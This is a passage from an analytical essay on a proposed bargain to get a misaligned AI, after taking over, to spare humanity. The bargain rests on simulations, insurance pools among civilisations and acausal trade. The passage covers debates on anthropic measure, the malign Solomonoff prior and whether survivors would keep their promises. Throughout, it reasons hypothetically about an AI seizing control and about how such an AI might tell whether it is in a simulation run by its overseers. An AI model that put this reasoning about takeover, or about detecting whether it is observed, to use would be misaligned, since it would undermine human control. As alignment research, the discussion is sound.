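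Greenblatt supposed that Soares is 35 and that the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if he had never been born. A single quantum accident 35 years ago could have decided whether he was born. One quantum coin flip could therefore have changed humanity's chances by about one in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵, and 75 flips could presumably change them by much more. Greenblatt also considered a split only ten years ago, in which about ten flips might have changed the weather so that Soares avoided an illness and got an extra week's work done. A week is roughly a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the gain would still be about one in 10 trillion.

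Soares asked what determinism had to do with it. He argued that if you didn't know whether the world would survive, you wouldn't give up just because the answer was already determined. He added that his choices matter in the worlds where they affect humanity's survival, and he works with those worlds in mind. Another commenter compared safety work to voting, which people may have reason to do even if no single vote decides an election.

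The bridge example helps separate what each side has shown. A crew that reinforces the steel does so in nearly every branch, so the bridge holds in nearly every branch. Their work matters enormously, even though quantum luck hardly affects the result. Soares can therefore think his work is worthwhile without thinking that a few coin flips could have saved a world that failed.

Greenblatt's figure is also an average over different ways the world might be. In some, Soares's work makes a real difference, and in others the problem is too hard for his work to matter. An AI that has just taken over has good evidence that it is in the hard kind of world. Greenblatt noticed this difficulty and thought the argument roughly correct, but wasn't sure how to make it exact. He also conceded that the trade would be "rough" if only one branch in 10 billion had survivors, who couldn't make up for a year's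 delay even by giving everything they owned.

Soares eventually conceded that 75 flips would very likely be enough if one could start 50 years ago, because they would allow many changes in who was born. He had meant the extreme figure to apply to people who have already seen the skies darken and heard the factories coming, and he hadn't expected anyone to find that surprising.

### An insurance pool

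If humanity's own branches have too little to offer, other species might help. Greenblatt proposed a kind of insurance pool, in which civilisations that survive use some of their resources to rescue those that fail. A young civilisation that cares a lot about not dying has reason to join while it doesn't yet know which kind it will be.

Suppose three planets each have a 50% risk of losing control of their AI, and any one survivor has the resources to save the other two. If their fates are independent, people are lost only when all three planets fail, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. Joining the pool therefore cuts the risk to each planet's people from 50% to 12.5%. If the planets always succeed or fail together, no survivor is left to help when they fail, and the risk stays at 50%.

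The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that a common cause gives all three planets the same fate, and suppose that their fates are otherwise independent. The risk to each planet is then

0.5*c* + 0.125(1 − *c*).

If *c* is 80%, the pool lowers the risk only from 50% to 42.5%. Adding a thousand more planets would lower it to 40% but no further, because a common cause affects them all at once. One obvious common cause is that building a safe AI might be too hard for any civilisation at our level.

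Greenblatt thought the pool could still work if civilisations' outcomes were substantially correlated, because it needs only a few survivors. He asked Soares to consider the worst 10% of cases among civilisations that look about as competent as ours. Even there, he expected more than 0.1% of them to keep control of their AI, which he thought would easily be enough to rescue the rest.

Whether the survivors can offer enough depends on how much each gives. If 0.1% survive and each gives a thousandth of its resources, as Greenblatt suggested at one point, they can offer about a millionth of a universe for every universe lost. That is a hundred times Matolcsi's ceiling for a year's delay. If each gives a millionth, they can offer about a billionth, which is enough for a year's delay if there are no aliens but is below the ceiling.

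Soares, restating the proposal, reduced the figure by another factor of a thousand to account for distance, transaction costs and the need to beat rival offers, which leaves a trillionth. By Greenblatt's own estimates of the resources needed to spare people, a trillionth might persuade an AI to scan people's brains and run them as software, but probably not to keep the Earth habitable.

Soares's larger worry was that Greenblatt's 0.1% might be far too high. He thought there was a decent chance that failures across the pool are "hypercorrelated". Much of the risk he sees comes from the possibility that a far more capable civilisation could handle AI while Earth is nowhere close. If so, a pool of civilisations that look like ours would do little better than a pool of humanity's own branches. Neither Soares nor Greenblatt has evidence about how often civilisations at our level succeed, since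 nobody has observed even one attempt from start to finish.

### The smoker and the fine print

Soares also doubted that competent civilisations would want to join. He compared a civilisation whose incompetence is about to get it killed by AI to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. People don't enter a cancer insurance pool with someone in that condition, though they may help him out of charity.

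Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he ever smoked. He gave the example of a selfish society in which everyone has a one-in-ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A child could promise to give up a millionth of that fortune in return for excellent health care if the fortune never came. Many children would accept, and the pool would gain as well. Greenblatt thought civilisations were in the same position. If each now put its risk at 50%, but could learn by thinking harder that the true figure was either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, every one of them would rather sign before finding out.

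Soares answered that this was like a contract with a clause that made it void "if you try to read the fine print". He thought it can be reasonable to ignore a fact when making a decision, but only if one gains more by ignoring it than by knowing it. Someone who ignores a distant digit of pi loses almost nothing, but a civilisation that agreed to ignore how well it can think would lose much more, because it needs to think well to judge the offer. He expected competent civilisations to suspect that the others were trying to fleece them, and admitted that "we kinda are".

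Greenblatt denied that anyone had to trick a better civilisation into joining, because the pool could consist only of civilisations that look equally competent to begin with. If the risk is 85%, the figure he attributed to Soares, humanity has a 15% chance of being one of the civilisations that contribute, so it would bring something of value to the pool.

Faville offered another answer to the charge that the pool requires its members to think badly. Young civilisations like ours can't inspect aliens or rescue them, so the decision would fall to the powerful AI that a successful civilisation builds. That AI could set aside the question of how competent its makers had been without damaging its own reasoning, much as it could set aside a digit of pi. This seems a good reply, but it doesn't show that failures are independent. A member with sound reasons for joining might still find that all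 the others had failed too and none could help it.

### Other bidders

Soares thought that a competent civilisation that wanted insurance could find better uses for its money. If it contained a small group of rogues who might launch an AI too early, it would know them well and could probably work out exactly what their AI would want, so it could make that AI an offer directly. It could also create new copies of people who had died, without any bargaining. Soares expected options like these to use up the insurance budget before any of it went to saving strangers.

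In his 2022 essay, he had made a similar point about whoever might be running simulations of our world. Even if they would reward an AI for behaving in some way, they could choose any number of behaviors. He asked why they should choose saving humans over, say, building giant gold obelisks. He didn't think the small amount that anyone out there cares about us would outbid everything else.

The commenter TsviBT suggested that humans might have a rival trading partner from Earth's own past. If relatives of the crocodiles, already flourishing in the Triassic period, went on to build a friendly AI in 20% of the branches since then, while humans did so in only 0.01%, the crocodiles' descendants would have 2,000 times as much to offer as ours. An AI that learned this might try to find out what the crocodiles wanted and largely ignore us. Matolcsi had earlier answered a similar suggestion about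 crows by pointing out that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for a bargain that would protect its relatives, whereas many people now fear losing to AI and do wish for one.

The rival bidder could also be a misaligned AI. Lucius Bushnaq observed that if people can run simulations to influence young AIs, an AI that has already won can do the same. Let *p* be the share of branches in which humans win, and suppose it is small. If they run *s* simulations in each of those branches, an AI in each of the other branches can run *m* simulations in which the young AI is free to do as it likes. The fraction of simulated AIs under human control is then about

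*ps* / (*ps* + *m*).

If humans win in one branch in a million and run a billion simulations each time, *ps* is 1,000. Each AI that wins then needs only 100,000 simulations to cut the fraction to 1%.

This objection holds if the AI decides by counting simulations, but not if it adds up the rewards it will receive. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards, so a rival AI would still have to offer more than the people who want Earth as a home.

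Other bids interfere with a rescue only if they ask for something the AI can't provide while leaving people alone. It could build gold obelisks around a distant star for one customer, spare the Earth for another, and collect payment from both. Greenblatt mentioned that some aliens might pay a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on a planet's original inhabitants. That bid would compete with a rescue, but he was skeptical that such aliens would win. He also noted that an AI can copy scanned minds freely, so two customers who wanted the same people could both have them. Soares guessed that if anyone does pay for us, the buyers are more likely to be aliens who want stored copies of human minds than humanity's own relatives in other branches.

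## The objection that the answer depends on an unsettled question of measure

Even if the survivors have plenty to offer, the offer's value to the AI depends on how it weighs copies of itself, simulations and whole worlds. People disagree about how to weigh these, and different methods can lead the same AI to opposite choices.

The simplest method is to count real and simulated takeovers. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi supposed that civilisations keep control of their AI in half of all branches, and that each of these civilisations runs two simulations of a takeover. For every two civilisations, there is then one real takeover and two simulated ones. An AI that has just seized a planet, and knows nothing else about its position, should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. If only one civilisation in 1,000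 succeeded, each successful one would have to run about 2,000 simulations to keep the probability at 2/3.

### A trillion simulations in a billionth of reality

Soares thought the number of simulations made no difference. He supposed that humanity survives in one branch in a billion and runs a trillion simulations of the AI there, so that simulated takeovers outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. An AI that wants to fill reality with tiny spirals can still choose whichever action leads to more spirals in total, without working out where it probably is. If it takes the universe it observes, it gets a universe in almost all of reality. If it holds back, the survivors can give it at most what they own in a billionth of reality.

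In this comment, Soares misread Matolcsi as asking for the whole universe. He later added a note that the criticism fails if people ask for only one planet, but he stood by his point about counting.

A short calculation shows why both parts of the note are right. Let *m* be the share of reality that has survivors, *n* the number of simulations they run, and *r* the number of planets they pay for each. Suppose that sparing people costs a real AI one planet. An AI that adds up planets across all of reality gains by sparing people when

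*mnr* > 1 − *m*.

With Soares's numbers and Matolcsi's ten planets per simulation, the left side is 10,000, so the AI gains about 10,000 planets for each one it gives up. If the survivors instead set aside only ten planets in total and split them among the trillion simulated AIs, simulated takeovers are still a thousand times as common as real ones, but the offer is worth only a hundred-millionth of a planet. The value of the offer depends on the total payment, *nr*, and the share of reality in which the survivors make it.

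An AI that multiplies its probability of being in a simulation by the reward arrives at the same inequality. Counting and weighing therefore agree whenever the AI takes the size of the reward into account, but not when it simply acts as though the most likely world were the real one.

Habryka thought that counting observers could justify far too many conclusions. He imagined someone tired of hearing that AI progress would be fast, who promised to run huge numbers of simulations of early Earth in which it was slow. Most people who ever discussed the question would then live in a world where progress was slow. Greenblatt replied that the trade could change what an AI does in base reality, and so could save lives even if only base reality matters.

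### When an offer is a threat

An AI might instead care about what happens to it, averaged over all its copies. If nobody ran simulations, every copy would rule a universe. With a trillion simulations in a billionth of reality, about 999 in every 1,000 copies would be simulated, and those would get ten planets if they behaved and a server if they didn't. The survivors would have made this AI much worse off, and would have done so only because they expected it to give in.

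Soares called this a threat in the technical sense, and argued that a sane reasoner would ignore it, because nobody would have had a reason to run the simulations if the AI were the sort to refuse. Matolcsi answered that he was bargaining with AIs that want paperclips, and that he never threatened to destroy any paperclips. Greenblatt accepted that simulating AIs that want other things could be a threat. He preferred to set that case aside, but thought a deal might be possible with an AI that was happy to be simulated in exchange for perhaps a millionth of a universe.

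Matolcsi's rule that every simulated AI should be better off for having existed doesn't remove the problem if the AI averages its experiences across copies, because a copy can be better off for having existed and still lower the average. If the AI added up its good experiences instead, it would count the extra copies as a benefit.

### Gas in a box

Soares also doubted that the survivors would simulate the right AIs. The survivors would know that AIs had destroyed many civilisations, but they would have trouble telling real civilisations from merely plausible ones. He put the problem in terms of entropy, which here measures how many possibilities remain open. Someone who can't tell which of 2^*N* equally likely candidates is the right one has *N* bits of entropy.

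He compared the survivors' task to describing a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner and has long since spread out. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but if time ran backwards, that arrangement almost certainly wouldn't return to the corner as the real gas would. Starting from a made-up arrangement ten minutes earlier hardly helps. One has to start with the gas in the corner. By analogy, the survivors might have to start their simulations at the big bang.

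Soares argued that if the survivors spread their simulations over 2^*N* candidates, the AI's chance of being in one is about 2^−*N* times its chance of being real. That factor is about one in a thousand for *N* = 10 and one in 10¹⁵ for *N* = 50. He guessed that *N* would still be more than 50 even after the survivors had devoted whole stars to the problem, and he thought 1,000 quite possible. If *N* were 50 and there were survivors in one branch in a billion, all the 4 × 10²² stars they might own would be worth about 4% of one star to the AI.

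Matolcsi used a thought experiment to argue that the survivors needn't simulate the right AI. God tells two AIs that they are the only two in the universe, and that one of them is in a simulation. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many other ways. An AI that gives up a planet will get ten real planets in return if it is the simulated one, and nothing if it is the real one. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet. Soares replied that this result depends on God's announcement. Nobody tells a real AI that there is only one simulated AI, so it must consider all the others that the simulators might have chosen.

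Matolcsi answered that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It knows the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have and the name of the person who ran the laboratory. Each of these facts could have been different, in a real world or a simulated one. If specifying them all takes *N* bits, the probability of seeing exactly these facts is 2^−*N* in either case. The two factors cancel, and an AI that started at 2/3 stays at 2/3. This seems correct as long as the AI can't tell which details could have arisen in a real history. If it can, any mistake the simulators make may reveal the simulation.

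### The length of a description

The commenter dxu thought that Matolcsi's answer failed for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction is a formal method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives a program *k* bits long a starting weight of 2^−*k*, then predicts by a weighted vote. These starting weights, called the Solomonoff prior, halve with each extra bit of program length.

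A program for a real AI has to compute the branching universe and then locate the AI in it. dxu argued that a program for a simulated AI must compute the same universe, find a spacefaring civilisation in it, and then find a particular simulation that the civilisation is running. If the extra step takes 20 bits, the simulated AI gets about a millionth of the real AI's weight. dxu thought that even many such simulations wouldn't make up the difference, because most of them would happen much later, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from.

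Matolcsi thought the two descriptions would be equally long because each has to specify a branch, a planet, and a time and place on that planet. If a computer simulation seemed harder to point to, the survivors could let life evolve on a real planet and watch it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a similar argument by Wei Dai. The simulators develop naturally from the starting conditions of their universe, so the program doesn't have to describe their technology separately. Describing a full-scale physical copy of a planet then takes about as many bits as describing the original.

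Soares replied that this would be true if the survivors had only one simulation they could run. If they have 2^*N* to choose from, specifying one takes another *N* bits. Similarly, suppose the shortest way to describe each simulation they do run is to locate the building, which takes *L* bits, and give a serial number, which takes another log₂*n* bits if the building runs *n* simulations. Each simulation then has a weight of 2^−*L*/*n*, and together they have a weight of 2^−*L*, whether there are ten or a trillion. On Dai's way of pointing, a trillion physical copies would have about a trillion times the weight of one.

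Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists two well-known problems with the method: the weights depend on which universal computer runs the programs, and no computer can calculate them exactly. Choosing the computer is like choosing a programming language. If switching languages shortens the description of simulations by ten bits relative to real worlds, the odds that the AI is in a simulation rise by a factor of about a thousand. Neth notes that different versions of the method converge as more data comes in. This is little help to the young AI, because a good simulation supplies the same data as a real world until after the AI has made its choice.

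### What Soares withdrew and what he kept

When the exchange stalled, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would side with him. The judges never had to decide. As the two worked out the terms in private, Matolcsi changed Soares's mind about entropy.

Soares accepted that the survivors could watch for real alien species in their own part of space, and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI, instead of inventing a species. He also accepted that the trade could work even if the survivors spread their simulations very widely, as long as the AIs couldn't tell that their worlds were simulated and their goals didn't differ predictably from those of real AIs. AIs as a whole would then control more of reality by accepting the offer, so each could expect to gain. He said his argument about concentrating on sufficiently real AIs had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

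But Soares still thought that the plan amounted to what he called "sale to local aliens". Survivors who find a misaligned AI can buy its makers from it for one star and give them a second star to live on, without having to hide and test the AI. Describing the plan as a sale made it easier to see that the buyers might want people for strange reasons of their own, so Soares still expected the outcome to be weird rather than nice. He conceded that the share of buyers who were keeping a bargain was not vanishingly small. Matolcsi still wanted some artificial simulations, in case an AI noticed that there were no friendly aliens within its reach.

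Later, dxu reopened part of the question, arguing that most of the histories simulators would consider plausible happen nowhere. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner in a real history that no simulator had happened to copy would know at once that it was real. dxu acknowledged that this requires the reasoner to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Soares agreed that it may be pretty hard to fool a superintelligence in practice, and that simulators who can't do so have far less to bargain with unless they use real aliens. The entropy argument therefore leaves only a doubt about how convincing simulations can be.

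### Sleeping Beauty and the young AI

The dispute about counting is part of an older one in philosophy. Armstrong (2011) sets out the two most popular rules in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer gives each possible world its ordinary probability, then reasons as if it were randomly picked from the observers who exist in that world, within some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer reasons as if it were randomly picked from all the observers who might exist, given what it knows.

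The standard test is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed heads, that is her only awakening. If it landed tails, a drug makes her forget Monday and she wakes again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Self-sampling gives 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. Self-indication gives 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

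Matolcsi's example has the same structure if a single unknown fact decides the outcome everywhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that building a safe AI is easy, in which case the only takeovers are two simulated ones, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case there is one real takeover. Under self-indication, the AI should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. Under self-sampling, it should assign 1/2, even if the survivors run a trillion simulations. If there is only a one in a billion chance that survivors exist, and they would run a trillion simulations, the odds of being in a simulation are a thousand to one in favour under self-indication, while the probability under self-sampling is one in a billion.

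The two rules agree if luck decides the outcome separately in each branch, because then all three takeovers really exist. The choice of rule therefore matters most if Soares is right that the same facts decide the outcome almost everywhere.

Self-sampling also depends on the reference class, which so far has contained only AIs that have just taken over. If it instead contains everyone who ever lives, the sizes of the worlds' populations matter. For example, a failed world might have 10¹¹ inhabitants, including one AI that really takes over, and a successful world 10²⁰, including two AIs in simulated takeovers. A random inhabitant of the successful world is then much less likely to be one of these AIs than a random inhabitant of the failed world. If the two worlds are equally likely, the AI's chance of being in a simulation falls from 1/2 to about two in a billion.

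*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) describes how both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under self-indication, the Presumptuous Philosopher is almost certain, without consulting astronomers, that the universe is very large, because a large universe has more observers. But without self-indication, it is hard to refute the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live.

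Betting arguments haven't settled the matter either. Conitzer (2017) explains in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that they generally favour the answer 1/3. But people who answer 1/2 can sometimes resist these arguments, particularly if they use evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what one's copies will choose.

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these cases. He points out that someone who combines self-sampling with evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as someone who combines self-indication with causal decision theory. In his view, the question to settle is what the copies care about. They may share a cause, such as making paperclips, or each may care only about itself, or they may want the highest total or average wellbeing.

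The same distinction between totals and averages affects how many planets the survivors must give the AI. Suppose again that there is one chance in a billion that they exist, and that they run a trillion simulations. An AI that adds up what all its copies receive will accept a little over a thousandth of a planet per simulation, or a billion planets in total. An AI that averages needs a billion planets per simulation, or 10²¹ in total, which is one for every star within reach on Ord's minimum count. If the survivors run only one simulation, a billion planets is enough for either AI. Running more simulations therefore only increases the number of planets they must give an AI that averages.

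### Simulators with other aims

AIs that have already taken over can also run simulations, and Bushnaq objected that these could far outnumber the ones humans run. Suppose again that for every real takeover, humans run 1,000 simulations and AIs run 100,000. An AI's chance of being in a human simulation is then about 1%, and its chance of being in base reality is about 0.001%. If the humans give the AI ten planets for sparing people, sparing them gains it a tenth of a planet on average and loses it a hundred-thousandth of a planet. The ratio is 10,000 to one, the same as it would be without the AI-run simulations.

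The extra simulations make a difference only if the AI has something to lose in them. An AI that valued a simulated planet as much as a real one would lose a planet 99% of the time by sparing people, so it would refuse to spare them.

Bushnaq himself doubted that there would be an arms race of simulations. In his analogy, Alice and Bob could fight over a pie, and Alice would win with probability 1 − *p*. Bob can expect to negotiate a share of roughly *p*, and promising to simulate Alice afterwards doesn't get him a larger one. Bushnaq didn't know whether humanity's share would be enough for a billion years, a year or an hour.

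An AI that wants above all to survive could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and give every copy eternal life. Matolcsi admitted he didn't know how to reason about this plan. He thought such an AI would still have good reason to spare people on Earth, since it would lose very little by doing so and might be in a simulation run by humans.

Simulators elsewhere might not be friendly to humans. This worry underlies the claim that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", which Christiano made in a 2016 blog post. Xu (2020) explains the core argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The shortest program that predicts what a person will see may be one that runs another universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If they want the person to act in a certain way, they can change the simulation and so change the prediction. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in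 *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument had never made sense to them.

Two months after his proposal, Matolcsi (2024) argued in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry is a form of anthropic capture and doesn't depend on the length of programs. He imagined that humans ask an honest machine whether their president will later approve of fighting some aliens or of giving in to them. By any normal calculation, the humans should fight. But the machine reasons that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computing power, run by someone who wants to influence machines like it, and that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are. It concludes that the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it a contented president if the humans give in, so it predicts that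 giving in will turn out better.

Matolcsi thought the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value, because a decision about the border matters enormously in base reality but hardly at all in a short simulation. He thought there was a decent chance that he himself was in a simulation, and that a message thanking him for his work would appear in the sky when he finished writing. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because any winnings would be worthless if his world was about to end.

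The story does not fit well with his earlier proposal that a young AI would think first of simulators descended from people like us. If human values are unusual, an AI that decides by counting simulations may serve someone else. But a bargain over real planets still makes sense on his second account, because the AI can compare the ten planets it might gain with the one it might lose.

Wyeth once dismissed the malign-prior argument and now thinks it isn't obviously flawed, but still guesses that it fails in practice. For the argument to work, another universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight the longer nobody interferes.

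### Infinite worlds

All these numbers depend on the number of takeovers being finite. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many real takeovers and infinitely many simulated ones. Someone could list them as two simulated, one real, two simulated, one real and so on, and conclude that two thirds are simulated. Someone else could list the same takeovers as one simulated, three real and so on, and conclude that a quarter are, even though both lists include every takeover. Getting an answer requires a measure whose weights add up to 1.

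One proposal uses description length to weight both universes and the moments within them. A universe gets more weight if its laws are simple, and a moment gets more weight if it is easy to locate. Matolcsi finds the first part intuitive and the second "very wacky". A friend of his who accepts the second part once joked that humanity's souls must have benefited when people created the hottest object in the known universe, because it made everyone nearby easier to locate. If this measure is right, the survivors might do better to run one simulation beside a landmark than a trillion in an ordinary place. Matolcsi has no better measure, but he doesn't see why a real planet under a screen of fake stars should count for less than Earth.

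Matolcsi also suggested simulating AIs in small universes, so that a young AI would suspect that the real universe was far larger than its own and offered correspondingly larger rewards. Greenblatt replied that this wouldn't quite work, because one would have to offer more in return for saving people in places with more measure. Matolcsi restated the idea as a chain in which larger universes rescue smaller ones in the hope that still larger ones will rescue them. The inhabitants of the largest universe have no selfish reason to take part once they know where they are. Matolcsi didn't know what to think if there is no largest universe.

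### Which offers survive a change of measure

The survivors can allocate the same number of planets in different ways, and no allocation suits every AI. In the table, the chance that survivors exist is one in a billion, and the AI gives up one planet but loses no time by sparing people. The larger number, 10¹³ planets, is about one for every 100 million stars within reach.

| How the AI decides | Ten planets for each of a trillion simulations | 10¹³ planets for one simulation | Ten planets split among a trillion simulations |
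|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up planets across all of reality | spares people | spares people | refuses |
| Uses self-sampling and considers only its own reward | refuses | spares people | refuses |
| Counts takeovers and acts on the likeliest case | spares people | refuses | spares people |

The survivors can't satisfy all three AIs by combining the first two offers. The AI that uses self-sampling would assign a very low probability to being in the simulation with the large reward, because there are a trillion others.

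In Greenblatt's version, the survivors predict the AI without running it, so there are no copies to dispute. But this works only for the AI in the first row, and it still depends on how much measure the survivors have. If their share is anywhere near Soares's threshold of 2⁻⁷⁵, they can't get the AI to leave humanity even one star by any of these methods.

The AI and the survivors may also disagree about measure. Greenblatt expects people to eventually resolve the problems of infinite ethics with something like a measure, but says they might disagree about which one. If the chance of survival is one in a billion, survivors must offer at least a billion planets to save one. If the AI gives their worlds a thousandth of the weight that they do, the minimum rises to a trillion. A disagreement of 40 bits in description length, which is a factor of about a trillion, would raise it to 10²¹ planets,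 or one for every star they could reach.

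## The objection that neither side can be relied on to carry out the trade

Suppose the survivors own enough to pay an AI for sparing people, and the AI gives their worlds plenty of weight. Once they are safe, the survivors may still spend the resources on something else. The AI may never take the offer seriously, or may kill everyone before it thinks the offer through.

### A promise about action figures

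Matolcsi published his proposal with a promise that, if he lived to see a good future, he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations and rewards. He gave readers two weeks to find a flaw in the plan before he confirmed the promise. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after powerful AI has arrived safely, and to carrying out the plan if it still seems good then. He found acausal trade "potentially really scary" and didn't want anyone to make stronger commitments than necessary.

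Dai doubted that a commitment was possible. Nothing people can do today would bind them after they have won, so nobody knows whether they would go through with the plan. He thought this greatly weakened the argument.

Matolcsi wanted to promise anyway because he expected his view of the trade to change. He is now afraid that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny fraction of the universe to prevent it seems to him an obviously good deal. A million years after a success, he and his friends would all be alive, and ten planets would seem a lot to give up in a strange trade. He didn't trust his future self to "think carefully", because that self would have nothing at stake and might decide that he had been a total utilitarian all along. He meant the promise to urge his future self to save people regardless.

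Dai asked why the future self would listen. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever got rich, but as an adult he would ignore the vow. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known some adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

Matolcsi thought the example supported his side. If the child solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures, or $100 out of $10 billion, he would usually keep his word. Matolcsi also agreed with Shlegeris that a blanket commitment would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail between distant parties. He suggested a weaker promise to carry out the scheme if it has no serious additional downsides and its costs and benefits are roughly what they seemed to be in 2024. This would release him if the trade turned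 out to be dangerous, but not just because he was no longer afraid.

Dai thought future people might honour even this only out of moral uncertainty, if they suspected they owed something to their former selves, and he didn't expect them to think so. He also thought the $100 comparison was misleading. A billionaire has already bought what he wants most, so his last $100 does little for him, but a civilisation that turns stars into good lives doesn't run out of uses for stars in the same way. One hundred-millionth of 10²¹ stars is 10¹³ stars. If each could support as many people as Earth does now, the survivors would be giving up ten trillion Earths' worth of people to save one Earth.

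The AI doesn't need to be sure of payment, however. The commenter avturchin pointed out that a young AI won't know whether people will keep the promise either, and suggested that it would put the chance at one half and still accept. If *f* is the probability it gives to being paid, the offer is worth

*f*/(*XY*)

of a universe instead of 1/(*XY*). With Greenblatt's figures and *f* at one half, this is 1 in 200 million, still 25 times what the AI would lose by a year's delay if there are no aliens. In terms of Soares's coin flips, an even chance of payment uses up one flip and a chance of one in a thousand uses up ten. Moderately unreliable survivors could therefore still be good enough trading partners. But the AI has no particular reason to choose one half. It can read Dai's arguments too, and if they are right about what rich civilisations want, *f* might be very small.

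Greenblatt didn't think a commitment was needed except under fairly narrow assumptions. This fits his version of the trade, in which the AI responds to what it expects survivors to do and a promise matters only as evidence of that. A promise adds little if survivors would compensate the AI anyway, and a clever enough AI will recognize a promise they wouldn't keep.

Survivors might also keep promises to protect their standing with other civilisations. On Redwood Research's blog, a commenter in a discussion of deals with early AIs considered the idea that a civilisation that breaks its promises would "decorrelate" itself from those that keep theirs, and so lose them as trading partners. The commenter didn't see how a civilisation could decorrelate itself. Breaking a promise is evidence that similar civilisations also break theirs, which is bad news only if AIs would have been more willing to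 trade with civilisations that kept their promises.

### What else the winners could buy

Soares had his own reason to think the winners would spend their resources elsewhere. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. If so, moving resources from the branches where humanity won to the branches where it lost would be wasteful even if the AI took nothing for itself.

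Matolcsi answered that many people clearly think Earth is worth a few extra planets, and that they could give up those planets from their own shares without asking the utilitarians. At even odds of success, the combined shares of 80 people would cover a year's delay, and finding enough donors among eight billion people doesn't seem hard.

The trade could be hard to carry out if the survivors don't divide the universe into private shares, or if they all come to agree. Soares's other comments suggested to Matolcsi that everyone's values might converge after enough reflection. Matolcsi thought the future would not be very glorious if not even a tiny faction still wanted to save Earth, or if such a faction wasn't allowed to act. He may be right, but an AI deciding whether to spare people has to predict what the survivors will do, and they could still all come to refuse.

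Matolcsi also accused Soares and Yudkowsky of a lack of candour. They tell people that AI will very probably kill their children. Matolcsi argued that if the real obstacle is that winners would rather have more fun, the two should also say that setting aside a billionth of humanity's future resources could greatly reduce the danger. The complaint is fair if this is their main objection, but Soares puts more weight on how few survivors there may be.

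People who want to help the dead might find a way that takes fewer resources than trading with an AI. Soares pointed out that survivors could make new copies of people who died in other branches. They would have no records of anyone born after the branches split, but avturchin suggested a method that might work without records, in which survivors use a quantum event to pick a possible person at random. A single pick has almost no chance of producing any particular person, but if survivors in every branch do this, each lost person may appear in some branch. The survivors could settle eight billion such people on a single planet, while Greenblatt's offer of a millionth of a universe comes to 10¹⁵ stars.

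Not everyone would regard this as a rescue. Soares recalled a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, lost, and was sad that a different person, in another branch, would get to eat it. He conceded that it is easier to argue that somebody with your genes and childhood will wake up elsewhere than that you will survive, but he didn't think it was honest to tell people on that basis that they won't really die. Survivors who think a copy is as good as the original have little reason to trade with an AI. Those who, like Matolcsi, don't want their friends killed still have a reason to, because recreating people afterwards doesn't prevent the killing. The option therefore removes only some of the donors.

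### Would an updateless civilisation pay?

An updateless civilisation would carry out its side of the trade after winning, without needing to have promised, if doing so had looked like the best policy before it knew the outcome. DiGiovanni agreed with Dai that old commitments do not bind a future self, but found this an odd position for Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, since the theory seems to require people to honour a policy they would no longer choose.

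Dai replied that if his future self follows something like the theory, it will be because he then thinks it is right, according to his best understanding of philosophy, and not because of a past commitment. He already had doubts about the theory, and he was even more opposed to building it into AIs, which might keep using it forever if following it never leads them to replace it. So the person best placed to say that updateless survivors would carry out their side of the trade does not expect the theory to settle the matter for them.

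Even a fully updateless civilisation would pay only if it had the right values to start with. Let *p* be its chance of winning as it looked beforehand, *c* the share of its universe that it would pay if it won, and *v* the value it puts on saving its own planet if it lost, measured as a share of a universe. The policy of paying is worth adopting when

(1 − *p*)*v* > *pc*.

At even odds, the policy is worth adopting only if *v* is larger than *c*. A total utilitarian who sees Earth as one inhabited planet among at least 10²¹ possible ones puts *v* at 10⁻²¹ or less. If *c* is one hundred-millionth, that person would reject the policy both before and after the outcome was known. Someone who would give a millionth of a universe for Earth would adopt it and, if they reasoned updatelessly, would still carry it out once they were safe. Dai's point about stars and lives therefore applies whichever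 decision theory the survivors use.

### Deciding in the middle of a takeover

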